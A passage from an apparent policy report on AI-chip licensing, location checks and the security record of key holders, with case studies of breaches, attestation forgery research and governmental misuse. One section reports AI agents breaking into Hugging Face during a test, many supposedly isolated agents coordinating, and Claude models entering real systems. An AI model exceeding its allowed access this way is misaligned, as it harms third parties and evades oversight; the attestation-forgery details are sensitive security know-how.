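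The licensing authority will usually know about an outage first, but it may want to hide its own mistake. Chip makers and owners would both benefit from a suspension, so neither should be able to declare one. Congress could let the authority grant a single, publicly announced 14-day extension and require a separate body, such as the government's cybersecurity agency, to approve anything longer. That body should also be able to use the emergency key if the authority itself has failed.

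Smugglers might cause an outage to get a suspension, since a week is long enough to fly chips to another country. The authority should therefore recheck every chip when service returns, starting with those that are slow to reappear.

### Who bears the losses

In the seven-day outage example, the 23,300 chips would stop for an average of three and a half days each, losing about 1.96 million hours of computing. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that time would be worth $3.9 million, or $39 for each chip in the regime. The full cost could be much higher, because customers would also lose unfinished training runs and services that depend on the chips.

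Under present US law, the owners would probably bear most of these losses if a federal agency ran the system. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some kinds of negligence, but not over policy choices that the law leaves to officials. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act excludes injuries suffered in a foreign country, even when the negligence happened in the United States. Most losses caused by an American regime for exported chips would occur abroad.

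Owners could recover more of their losses from a private holder, depending on their contracts. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. A chip maker or licensing company would want a similar limit, and owners could hardly refuse if the law required them to use its service.

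If Congress ever required operating licences, it could create a fund, financed by a charge on each chip, to compensate owners for outages without making them prove negligence. To encourage early renewal, the fund might cover only stoppages that an owner could not have avoided by renewing a week early. The licensing authority should repay the fund when its own carelessness caused the outage.

Money is a poorer remedy for other breaches. A falsely accused owner needs its next shipment released, and a company whose address has leaked needs to know in time to improve its security. If a stolen licence key lets barred chips run, the harm falls on whoever the export controls were meant to protect, and they will have nobody to claim compensation from.

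## How often comparable systems have been breached

Nobody has yet run a registry or licensing authority for AI chips, so evidence on how well one would resist intruders comes from organizations that hold similar keys and records. Five cases are well known and fairly well documented.

| Case | Holder | What the intruders obtained | How long they went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | A private company that issued website certificates | The use of its signing keys | About a month |
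| Office of Personnel Management, 2012–15 | A US government agency | Background files on millions of people | About 20 months for the first intruder, 11 for the second |
| Nvidia, 2022 | A chip maker | Two code-signing certificates, staff passwords and company files | About a week, according to the thieves |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A cloud company | A key that opened other people's email | A month, until a customer noticed |
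| US telephone companies, disclosed 2024 | Private companies that carry out wiretaps for the government | Call records, some private communications, and data about wiretaps | Months or longer |

### Signing keys

DigiNotar, an audited private company whose certificates the Dutch government relied on, resembled the certified independent operator that CSET recommends for chips. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's investigation for the Dutch interior ministry, found that an intruder entered through the company's public web servers on 17 June 2011. The servers that issued certificates had no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder reached them in two weeks through other machines on the company's network.

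DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without revealing the key. Some of the keys were already activated, so an intruder who controlled the servers used the module to sign at least 531 false certificates without needing to steal the keys.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate for Google, which became known only when somebody posted it publicly on 28 August. By then attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. The intruder had also tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar stored on the same servers, so investigators could no longer tell which of its certificates were genuine.

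Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, the Dutch state put its own director in charge of operations, and the company went bankrupt. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately reporting the attack to customers or the authorities.

Nvidia's loss was less damaging. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ copied what it said was a terabyte of the company's files and began to publish them. The files included two certificates, with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Both had expired, one in 2014, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working. Within days, criminals were using the certificates to pass off malware as Nvidia's. Microsoft advised administrators to set Windows to load only the Nvidia drivers they had approved.

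These keys did not sign the firmware on Nvidia's GPUs, and there is no public evidence that the thieves obtained the keys that do. In 2023, however, extortionists published firmware keys stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, including some that nobody can replace on computers already sold.

Lapsus$ also made the unusual demand that Nvidia remove a limit on how fast some of its gaming GPUs could mine cryptocurrency, and threatened to publish more of the company's files if it refused. Miners stood to gain far less from this than a barred AI company would gain from escaping an operating licence.

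*NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* (Tom's Hardware) reports a later intrusion at Brev, an Nvidia service that gives developers access to rented GPUs. The unauthorised activity spanned 16 days and may have exposed keys to customers' machines, though the investigation found no evidence of misuse.

### The Microsoft key

The theft from Microsoft is the best documented of the five, and its victims included the US Commerce Secretary, whose department contains BIS. A Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had obtained a key created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which show that an email user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it work for business and government accounts too. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private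 experts, concluded that the group could open essentially any account on Microsoft's online email service.

The group got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. It read the mailbox of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether after one replacement led to a major outage that year. It had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old. A chip licensing authority might also put off replacing keys for fear of an outage.

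The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. It was able to because it had paid for a premium service that recorded access to mailboxes and had written its own alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to search those records. Customers without the premium service could not see them. Microsoft disabled the stolen key eight days after the State Department's call, then replaced other keys, corrected the flaw and improved its monitoring.

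Microsoft never established how the group obtained the key. Its staff investigated 46 theories, and it left an inaccurate explanation on its website for six months. Microsoft suspects the theft is connected to a break-in by the same group in 2021. If that is right, the group may have had the key for two years before anyone noticed.

Warning the victims was also difficult. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's email about his password looked fraudulent, and other people dismissed theirs as spam. The board judged the intrusion preventable because other cloud companies already had controls that could have blocked or detected it.

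The board also reports that industry investigators link Storm-0558 to a 2011 theft from the security company RSA. RSA kept copies of the secret keys stored in its customers' login devices, which tens of millions of people used. It later offered to replace many of the devices. Some circuits in Petrie's off-switch design would require a licensing authority to keep a similar collection of secrets.

### Government files and wiretap systems

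The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, used to keep the files on people who had applied for security clearances. Intruders first gained access in July 2012, according to Identity Week. The government's cybersecurity team alerted OPM in March 2014, and OPM expelled the first intruder in May. By then a second had entered with a contractor's credentials, and it stayed until April 2015. Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership For Largest U.S. Government Data* puts the losses at 21.5 million people's files and 5.6 million fingerprints.

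*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff after a year-long investigation, blamed a foreign adversary for the theft. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*, the committee criticises OPM's leaders for neglecting basic security despite years of warnings from the agency's inspector general. OPM was subject to the kinds of oversight people cite in favour of a regulator, but its inspector general, who found the weaknesses in time, could not make the agency fix them.

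OPM's director resigned, the government paid for credit monitoring, and the Defense Department eventually took over most background checks. None of this could undo the theft, and people whose fingerprints were stolen cannot change them. The House report concluded that the full harm to American intelligence agencies would never be known.

A 1994 US law requires private telephone companies to be able to carry out court-approved wiretaps. In 2024, US officials disclosed that a Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of several of these companies. ASIS, an association of security professionals, names AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, and notes that China denies the allegations.

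The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. SecureWorld (2024) points out that this information could reveal whom American counterintelligence was watching.

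Opponents of mandated access often cite this case, and it supports part of their argument. A senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) described the wiretap systems as only one of several targets. The hackers could have stolen call records and listened to calls even without the 1994 law. But because of the law, the companies' networks also held information about government investigations, and the hackers copied some of it.

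Repairs were slow. The Record reported that in December 2024, about six months after the investigation began, officials said the hackers probably still had access. That month, CISA (2024) and its partners published advice on securing the networks. The following August, CISA (2025) was still warning that Chinese groups, whose activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon's, were seeking lasting access to networks in many countries.

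The telephone intrusion has not had an official review as thorough as the one on Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board had begun reviewing the intrusion, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

### Attestation keys in current hardware

All five of those intrusions began with a break-in at the holder, but research published in October 2025 showed that a machine's owner could extract an attestation key from the machine itself. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports the recovery of such keys from current Intel server processors, including some that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted. With a recovered key, the researchers could sign false statements about what a machine was running. They needed physical access to the machine, but their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000.

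Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's keys, but not the device identity key of an Nvidia GPU, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes as fixed in the hardware. However, customers who rent a GPU for confidential work must also trust the ordinary processor that controls it, and a forged Intel attestation undermined that trust. The researchers took an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, which let them run AI work with no protection while passing Nvidia's check.

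This matters less for location checks than for measures of workload. A landmark server times a reply signed by the GPU, so a borrowed GPU would reveal its own distance. But the verifier could no longer be sure that the GPU was part of the machine that presented it, or trust the software on that machine. Proposals to verify how someone trained a model often depend on such software. For instance, *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about generative AI models, assumes that both the Intel processor and the Nvidia H100 are trustworthy, so an owner who could forge Intel's attestations would defeat it.

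Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, meaning that it did not design the product to resist them. AMD gave the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for planning no fix to its own processors, which the attack also affects. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that an update could not solve the problem in current processors. Intel's older design for personal computers had stronger protection, which the company gave up in the server version to cover up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

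*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that a closely guarded data centre is harder to attack, because the attacker has to install a device in the machine. That should reassure a bank that rents computers from Google, but it does not help enforce export controls, because the suspected violator may own the data centre and employ the guards.

Chuang and colleagues found that some services that depend on attestations have responded by checking that the hardware is in a secure place. An export regime would instead use attestations to establish where the hardware is. Because attestations and evidence of location can each depend on the other, someone would still have to visit a sample of the machines.

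In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) described a small, cheap device that takes minutes to install and can be used to forge Intel attestation reports. The same month, XCA's *Mior* described a way to forge valid reports from AMD processors with software alone. A company that controls the host computer could do this without opening the machine, so locks and guards would not prevent it.

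A third problem is that a customer's software can check a genuine server and then send its data to a different one without detecting the switch. This can happen because the attestation protocol establishes what software is running but not where, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and covered in SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the customer's connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected a system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages.

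None of this work extracted an identity key from an Nvidia GPU, which may be better protected. But an export regime would need those keys to stay secret for as long as the chips were useful, even from owners with much more money than a university laboratory.

### AI agents and an authority that is always online

AI makes finding a way into a system less work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 joined the attack. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real outside systems. The models had been told they were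 in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

DigiNotar's intruder needed two weeks to get from the web servers to the certificate servers. Hundreds of AI agents could examine every exposed part of an authority's network at once and continue for months at little cost. An authority that renews licences every day cannot disconnect while it repairs a flaw, and neither can its update service. Its staff could use AI to find flaws before attackers do, helped by having all the source code, but they would still have to test each repair before installing it.

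A signing key is much less exposed if staff switch on the machine that holds it only four times a year, in a locked room. But the 2026 incidents show that people can be wrong about what they have disconnected. If a key holder says its signing machine is offline, outsiders should regularly try to connect to it.

All five breaches in the table happened before agents could do this, so the historical record probably understates the risk to any permanently connected holder.

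### Why the cases do not give a rate

Five famous breaches cannot show how often breaches happen, because nobody knows how many organisations held comparable keys and records over the same years or how many thefts remain undiscovered. The Microsoft theft might still be undiscovered if the State Department had bought the cheaper service. Organisations also have little reason to publicise failed attacks.

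Browser makers have trusted something like 50 website certificate companies at a time, which comes to about 750 company-years since 2011. In that period, intruders are known to have obtained false certificates by breaking into three organisations, namely DigiNotar, India's National Informatics Centre (a government body) and a partner of the issuer Comodo. That is roughly one case per 250 company-years, or 0.4 per cent a year. The true rate could be several times higher, especially for the years before public logs made false certificates easy to find.

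ICANN has held the internet's root key since 2010 with no known theft. The government offices that kept the Clipper keys never reported a theft either, but so few people used Clipper chips that a thief had little to gain.

Apple is a more demanding test because it has controlled which software runs on iPhones since 2007, and many people have wanted to get around its restrictions. They have found flaws in the phones' software and startup code, but nobody is known to have stolen the signing keys. Since 2009, Apple's servers have also signed a separate approval for each phone when its owner installs a new version of the operating system, which is close to what a licensing authority would do. Apple's record suggests that a large signing service can stay online for many years without losing its keys.

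A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A key with a 5 per cent chance of being stolen each year would have a 44 per cent chance of going 16 years without a theft (0.95<sup>16</sup>). At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 16 years without a theft rules out only annual risks above about 17 per cent. The record would also look clean if a theft had gone unnoticed.

The cases also leave out insiders. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years before his arrest in 1985. An employee who copied a chip licensing key could go unnoticed for just as long.

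### Does the record favour any kind of holder?

The table doesn't show whether companies are more likely to be breached than government agencies or independent operators. Companies appear most often, but they also hold most of the world's signing keys, and the table includes only one government agency and one independent operator.

Companies have more money for security than most agencies, but how well they protect their systems varies enormously. Microsoft could afford any protection, yet some of its competitors had better controls. Its decision to stop replacing keys shows that a company can worry more about an outage than about theft. Microsoft also controlled what the public knew about the cause until the review board pressed it for a correction.

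The OPM case shows that a public body can fail to protect records even though it answers to Congress. One agency's failings a decade ago are weak evidence of how careful BIS would be with a new system designed for the purpose. But BIS would attract the same kind of intruder, since a group tied to the Chinese government has already read the Commerce Secretary's email.

DigiNotar's independence did not make it more secure. It went bankrupt only after the harm was done, and a small company with little to lose might accept more risk than Microsoft would.

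Outsiders helped uncover the breach in three of the five cases. The government's cybersecurity team alerted OPM, the State Department alerted Microsoft, and an internet user in Iran drew attention to the false Google certificate. This is a reason to give someone outside the organization that holds the chip data enough access to notice a problem, whether that organization is BIS, Nvidia or an independent company.

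The best comparison in the record comes from DigiNotar, where the same intruder controlled all eight certificate servers. One server issued certificates for payments in shops, and its private key worked only after someone inserted a particular smartcard. According to the company, that card stayed in a vault throughout the break-in. If so, the intruder could not sign certificates with that key despite having full control of the server.

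## Whether a lawful holder would misuse the power

Storing a signing key on a smartcard in a vault can keep intruders from using it, but doesn't prevent misuse by the people entitled to open the vault. A lawful holder's misuse may even be legal, since the government that supervises the holder may have ordered it.

The best evidence is how governments have used similar powers. Most of it is about the United States, which would hold the powers in the Chip Security Act and has an unusually public record.

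### Leverage over other countries

A licensing authority could threaten to stop another country's data centres unless that country gave way in an unrelated dispute. If 30-day licences expired evenly through the month, half the country's chips would stop within 15 days of the first refusal. The authority could claim that a backlog had delayed renewals. Many countries would have few alternatives. A 2024 study cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* found that only 30 countries had public cloud sites offering GPUs.

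The United States has already bargained with export licences. In late May 2025, BIS told the main suppliers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement about six weeks later, after the two governments reached a deal covering Chinese exports of rare earth minerals, although the software was presumably as dangerous as before.

In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American programme. It restored access within days, after Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire. This was closer to suspending an operating licence, because Ukraine was already relying on the images.

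Location checks would add much less leverage. BIS could treat slow replies from a country's chips as suspicious and hold up the country's next shipment, but it can already delay shipments without location checks.

### Records put to other uses

A chip registry would be as useful to American intelligence agencies and armed forces as to a foreign thief, and BIS could give it to them if the law allowed.

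Something similar happened to SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain large numbers of these messages to trace terrorists' money. The public learned of this only in 2006. The Treasury could subpoena the messages because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. An independent chip operator with servers in the United States would be open to the same demands.

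An operator may also be less independent than it looks. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries. They rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. Customers had trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral.

Domestic agencies may also want the records. In 2025 the US Internal Revenue Service gave immigration officers the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, although it had long encouraged immigrants to file returns by promising confidentiality. A federal judge found that the transfer was probably unlawful, but only in November, after the officers had received the addresses.

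### From catching smugglers to controlling computing

A check on smuggling could grow into control over what people compute, and each step might have a good reason. Location checks cannot catch Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, so in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop such remote use. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Enforcing it requires information about cloud companies' customers, and a registry that already listed each chip's end user would be a convenient place to keep that information.

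*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would go further in this direction. It recommends that cloud companies verify and monitor high-risk AI workloads, much as banks must check their customers. CSIS is sceptical of the Chip Security Act, yet it supports monitoring what chips do, which is more intrusive than tracking them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* openly plans for the rules to expand. It starts with three: signed records of large training runs, a requirement that the most capable models run only on approved hardware, and regular check-ins by chips. A chip that missed its check-in would lose some capability but would not shut down. Governments could later add rules through a multilateral process, with civil liberties safeguards each time. A regime could therefore move, without anyone breaking a promise, from counting chips to deciding which models may run.

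The greatest danger is that whoever controls the licences could decide who builds advanced AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large GPU clusters, and China about 15 per cent. If Congress passed a domestic licensing bill like the one Representative Foster plans, a single agency could have power over most of the world's AI computing. A president who controlled that agency could cut off computing power to companies that refused to cooperate while the government's own chips kept running.

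That goes far beyond the June 2026 amendment, which does not require tracking inside the United States, let alone licences. It is also the hardest misuse to reverse, because the companies and officials who might resist would increasingly depend on AI that the government could switch off.

### Favouring some companies

A lawful holder is more likely to show favouritism than to misuse the power in a more dramatic way. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals of Nvidia's H200 chip for Chinese buyers. The president had already decided to allow such sales, so the pressure was not necessarily improper, but it suggests that licensing staff would struggle to resist a superior who wanted a particular result.

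In exchange for export licences, Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. The arrangement was legally doubtful from the start, because BIS may not charge for licence applications.

Firmer evidence comes from tariffs. The economist Veljko Fotak and colleagues studied thousands of requests for exemption from the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods. Companies were more likely to get exemptions if they had given more to Republican politicians, and less likely if they had given more to Democrats. Favouritism would produce this pattern, though the study cannot prove that officials looked at donations.

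The June amendment would allow the same thing. Commerce could let one cloud company attest to its own chips and make a competitor pay for audits. A difference in smuggling risk might justify that or might only be a pretext, and outsiders could tell which only if Commerce published its criteria.

Nvidia could also favour some customers over others. It owns stakes in some cloud companies, and Fleet Intelligence shows it how heavily each enrolled customer uses its chips. Nvidia could use that data to decide who gets scarce new chips, or to help a company it partly owns compete with rivals. There is no public evidence that it has done either.

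### The Chinese summons

Foreign governments may act on their suspicions before any misuse occurs. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under US limits. According to TRT World, the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

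The statement contained no technical evidence. A bill that would require tracking does not show that chips already have it, and the experts may have been describing what Nvidia could build. Even a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), described what would follow if Nvidia's chips "really" had such risks.

Five months later, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which makes the claim about location look partly right, though it works only where the customer has installed it. There is still no public evidence that anyone could shut down an H20 remotely, but Nvidia's denial could not cover firmware it might later sign under government orders.

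Beijing also had reasons to make the accusation whether or not it was true. CSIS notes that the summons came weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on H20 sales. The allegation gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips instead.

China's objections in 2026 were broader. In April the commerce ministry warned that a package of House bills would disrupt semiconductor supply chains (China Daily's *China warns against US export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026)). In July, responding to a plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other bills into the defence bill, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, according to Chow. In November the foreign ministry called Commerce's new rule on remote access, which is separate from the bill, "typical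 economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)).

None of these remarks mentions tracking or backdoors. If Congress dropped the tracking requirement, Beijing would probably object to the rest just as strongly.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, including Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips (summarised in Crouse, 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*). The trackers were meant to help build cases against suspected smugglers. Agents usually put them in the packaging but sometimes inside the servers, and some were as large as a smartphone. BIS, the FBI and the investigative branch of Homeland Security may have taken part, but all three declined to comment.

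heise's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers* suggests that there may have been something to China's suspicions after all. The report does show, if Reuters's unnamed sources were right, that American officials were willing to follow exported servers in secret. It does not support the claim about the H20. Someone added these devices after the chips had left the factory, and a buyer could find one and throw it away, as heise says some resellers in Asia did. A function in the chip's firmware would be much harder to find or remove, and it could affect every chip of that model instead of a few suspicious shipments.

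The difference may not reassure foreign buyers, who now know that US agencies will track hardware without telling its owner. They might more readily accept an openly announced location check if it replaced the hidden trackers, but the June amendment would not stop agents from using both.

### The prosecutor's email

European governments also had reason to worry. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

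Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft kept serving the court while one person lost access. Neither shows who closed the account or whether the court felt it had a choice.

An American sanctions order cut off an official of the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands from his email. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government. In June 2025 a French senator asked a Microsoft executive testifying under oath to guarantee that the company would never hand French citizens' data to the US government without French consent. The executive said he could not, though it had never happened.

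The case exposes a gap in most proposals for AI chips. Even if Congress forbade BIS to use licences as leverage, a sanctions order could still stop Nvidia or an American operator from serving a particular owner. Sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the people they list, and renewing an operating licence or answering a query about a revoked certificate might count as a service. Congress would have to exempt these services explicitly.

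In April 2025, before the news about Khan, Microsoft tried to reassure Europeans by promising to go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud services. It also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep the services running. A chip maker could store copies of its attestation software abroad in the same way. Sharing a licence signing key would be riskier, because whoever received a copy could license any chip.

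### Have buyers changed what they buy?

CSIS compares AI chips with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of American control over its software. The comparison shows that concern about foreign control can affect purchasing decisions, but not how much. CSIS also lists rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy as reasons, and in Switzerland the main public dispute was about the price.

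Sales of AI chips to China are even harder to interpret, because export bans, Chinese policy and security fears have all pushed them down.

| Event | Best-supported cause | Could fear of tracking explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia stopped selling the H20 to China in April 2025 | A new US licence requirement | No |
| H20 sales stayed small after Washington relented that summer | Beijing discouraged purchases and promoted Chinese chips | Partly: the alleged backdoors were one of its arguments |
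| About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | Beijing withheld import approval | Perhaps, as part of a wider fear of dependence |
| Nvidia later stopped shipping licensed chips to China | Unknown: Nvidia gave no reason | Unknown |

The chips in Hong Kong are the most informative case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the import delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, and notes that Chinese technology companies wanted the chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought a similar amount of computing power into China by the end of 2025. Chinese buyers were evidently willing to take Nvidia's chips, legally or not, even after China's regulator had accused the company of building in backdoors.

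US policy has affected Nvidia's sales in China much more visibly than any fear of tracking, and no tracking rule could cost the company more there than a ban. In August 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia still expected no data centre revenue from the country. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending in October before halting shipments, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, The Business Times reports.

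Nvidia's worldwide sales show no sign of a boycott. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter, up 110 per cent in a year, and licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of it. These figures are a weak test, because while chips are scarce another customer will replace one who refuses to be tracked. The quarter also ended before Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds.

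That requirement will allow a better test of whether tracking puts customers off. If it does, orders from foreign neoclouds should grow more slowly than orders from similar foreign companies that do not have to enrol. Nvidia has the data to make this comparison and should publish the results.

### The case that tracking would reduce coercion

Supporters can answer that the United States already has great power over foreign buyers. It can deny them chips altogether, and it often punishes whole countries for the conduct of a few companies. Xinhua reports that the November rule requires export licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because of a high risk of diversion to China. An honest data centre operator in Malaysia might well prefer a daily ping to waiting for a licence with each chip order.

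CSIS has doubts about a mandate but wants voluntary verification that would give trusted companies access on easier terms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly argues that chip makers would gain a wider market by selling hardware whose use governments could verify. This argument is persuasive for location checks, because the US government learns little from them that isn't already in an exporter's sales records, while an honest buyer could benefit greatly.

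However, the benefit has to be guaranteed by law. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix had "validated end user" status for their Chinese factories, so they did not need individual licences for some goods. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw this status, though it did not accuse either company of diverting anything. If a country accepts tracking in return for easier access, the law should entitle its companies to a specific benefit, such as a decision on each order within 30 days, and BIS should be able to withdraw that benefit only for a stated breach.

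The argument is much weaker for operating licences. Refusing an export licence stops a country from buying more chips, while refusing to renew an operating licence disables chips that it has already paid for and built services around.

### Which safeguards would help

Stating a narrow purpose in the statute would help if the statute also banned other uses. The March 2026 committee text quoted by Rehman concerned whether someone had illegally diverted a chip "to destinations of concern", which is specific enough for a judge to enforce. The June amendment includes a looser power to require further mechanisms that improve export compliance in general.

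A later legislature can remove any such limit, so deleting old records protects people better than promising not to share them. Congress lifted the confidentiality of US census records during the Second World War, and the Census Bureau then gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

How well limits on sharing work also depends on how easily staff can ignore them. The FBI improperly searched a foreign intelligence database more than 278,000 times, including for protesters and political donors, according to a court opinion released in 2023. By then, the FBI had changed its software so that staff had to opt in to searching the database and lawyers had to approve large batches of searches. Searches for Americans fell from about three million a year to about 120,000. A chip registry could require a case number for every search and keep a log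 that the searcher cannot edit.

Warrants would protect American owners more than foreign ones. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the constitutional rule against unreasonable searches does not cover a foreigner's property abroad, and most exported chips fall into that category. Congress could still require a judge's approval before BIS passed a foreign owner's records to an intelligence agency, but the judge would need specific facts to review the request properly. When the European Union let the US Treasury keep obtaining SWIFT data in 2010, it had Europol, its police agency, check each request. Europol's data protection inspectors soon complained that the written requests were too abstract to check properly.

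Owners cannot challenge a disclosure they never hear about. Immediate notice would warn a smuggler, so a court might let BIS delay it for 90 days at a time while an investigation continued. Outside auditors could then look for cases in which BIS had neither told the owner nor obtained a delay. They would need more authority than OPM's inspector general had, including the power to suspend a misused function. Foreign governments might have more trust in an arrangement like the SWIFT agreement, under which an official chosen by the EU works inside the US Treasury and can block individual searches.

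An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a power, but they usually keep it. Congress renewed the law behind the FBI's database in 2012, 2018 and 2024, though it used the last renewal to restrict searches for information about Americans. Expiry is riskier for operating licences, because fail-closed chips would stop working if the law lapsed and nobody could renew their licences. To prevent this, the statute would have to require the authority to issue every chip a permanent licence before closing.

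Court review of a refused licence could also come too late. A judge might take six months to decide that the authority had acted for political reasons, and a 30-day licence would run out long before then. Unless the authority had to keep renewing the licence until the court ruled, the applicant could go months without one before winning the case.

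## How little the holder needs to know or be able to do

Designers can make the choice of holder matter less by giving the holder less data and fewer powers over the chips. A later legislature can repeal legal limits on a holder, but no holder can leak a record it never collected or use a power that the chips do not give it. Each reduction also deprives honest investigators of data or powers they could have used.

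### Collecting less

A location check only needs to show whether a chip is inside its approved region. The landmark server has to measure the chip's reply time, but it can compare that time with the limit, record a pass and discard the measurement. Someone who copied the results would learn that a chip was in Malaysia but not in which building.

The chip could also blur the measurement. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could delay its reply until the timing only just confirms that it is in the right region. Suppose a chip is 100 km from a landmark and passes if it is within 1,000 km. An immediate reply would take one millisecond and reveal that the chip was within 100 km. If the chip waited another eight milliseconds, the timing would show only that it was within 900 km. Alternatively, the chip could time the landmark's replies itself and sign a statement that it is in an allowed area,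 so nobody else would have a measurement. The verifier would then have to trust the chip's report, and current chips offer weak protection against their own owners. The chip's network address could also reveal its rough location unless a relay hid the address.

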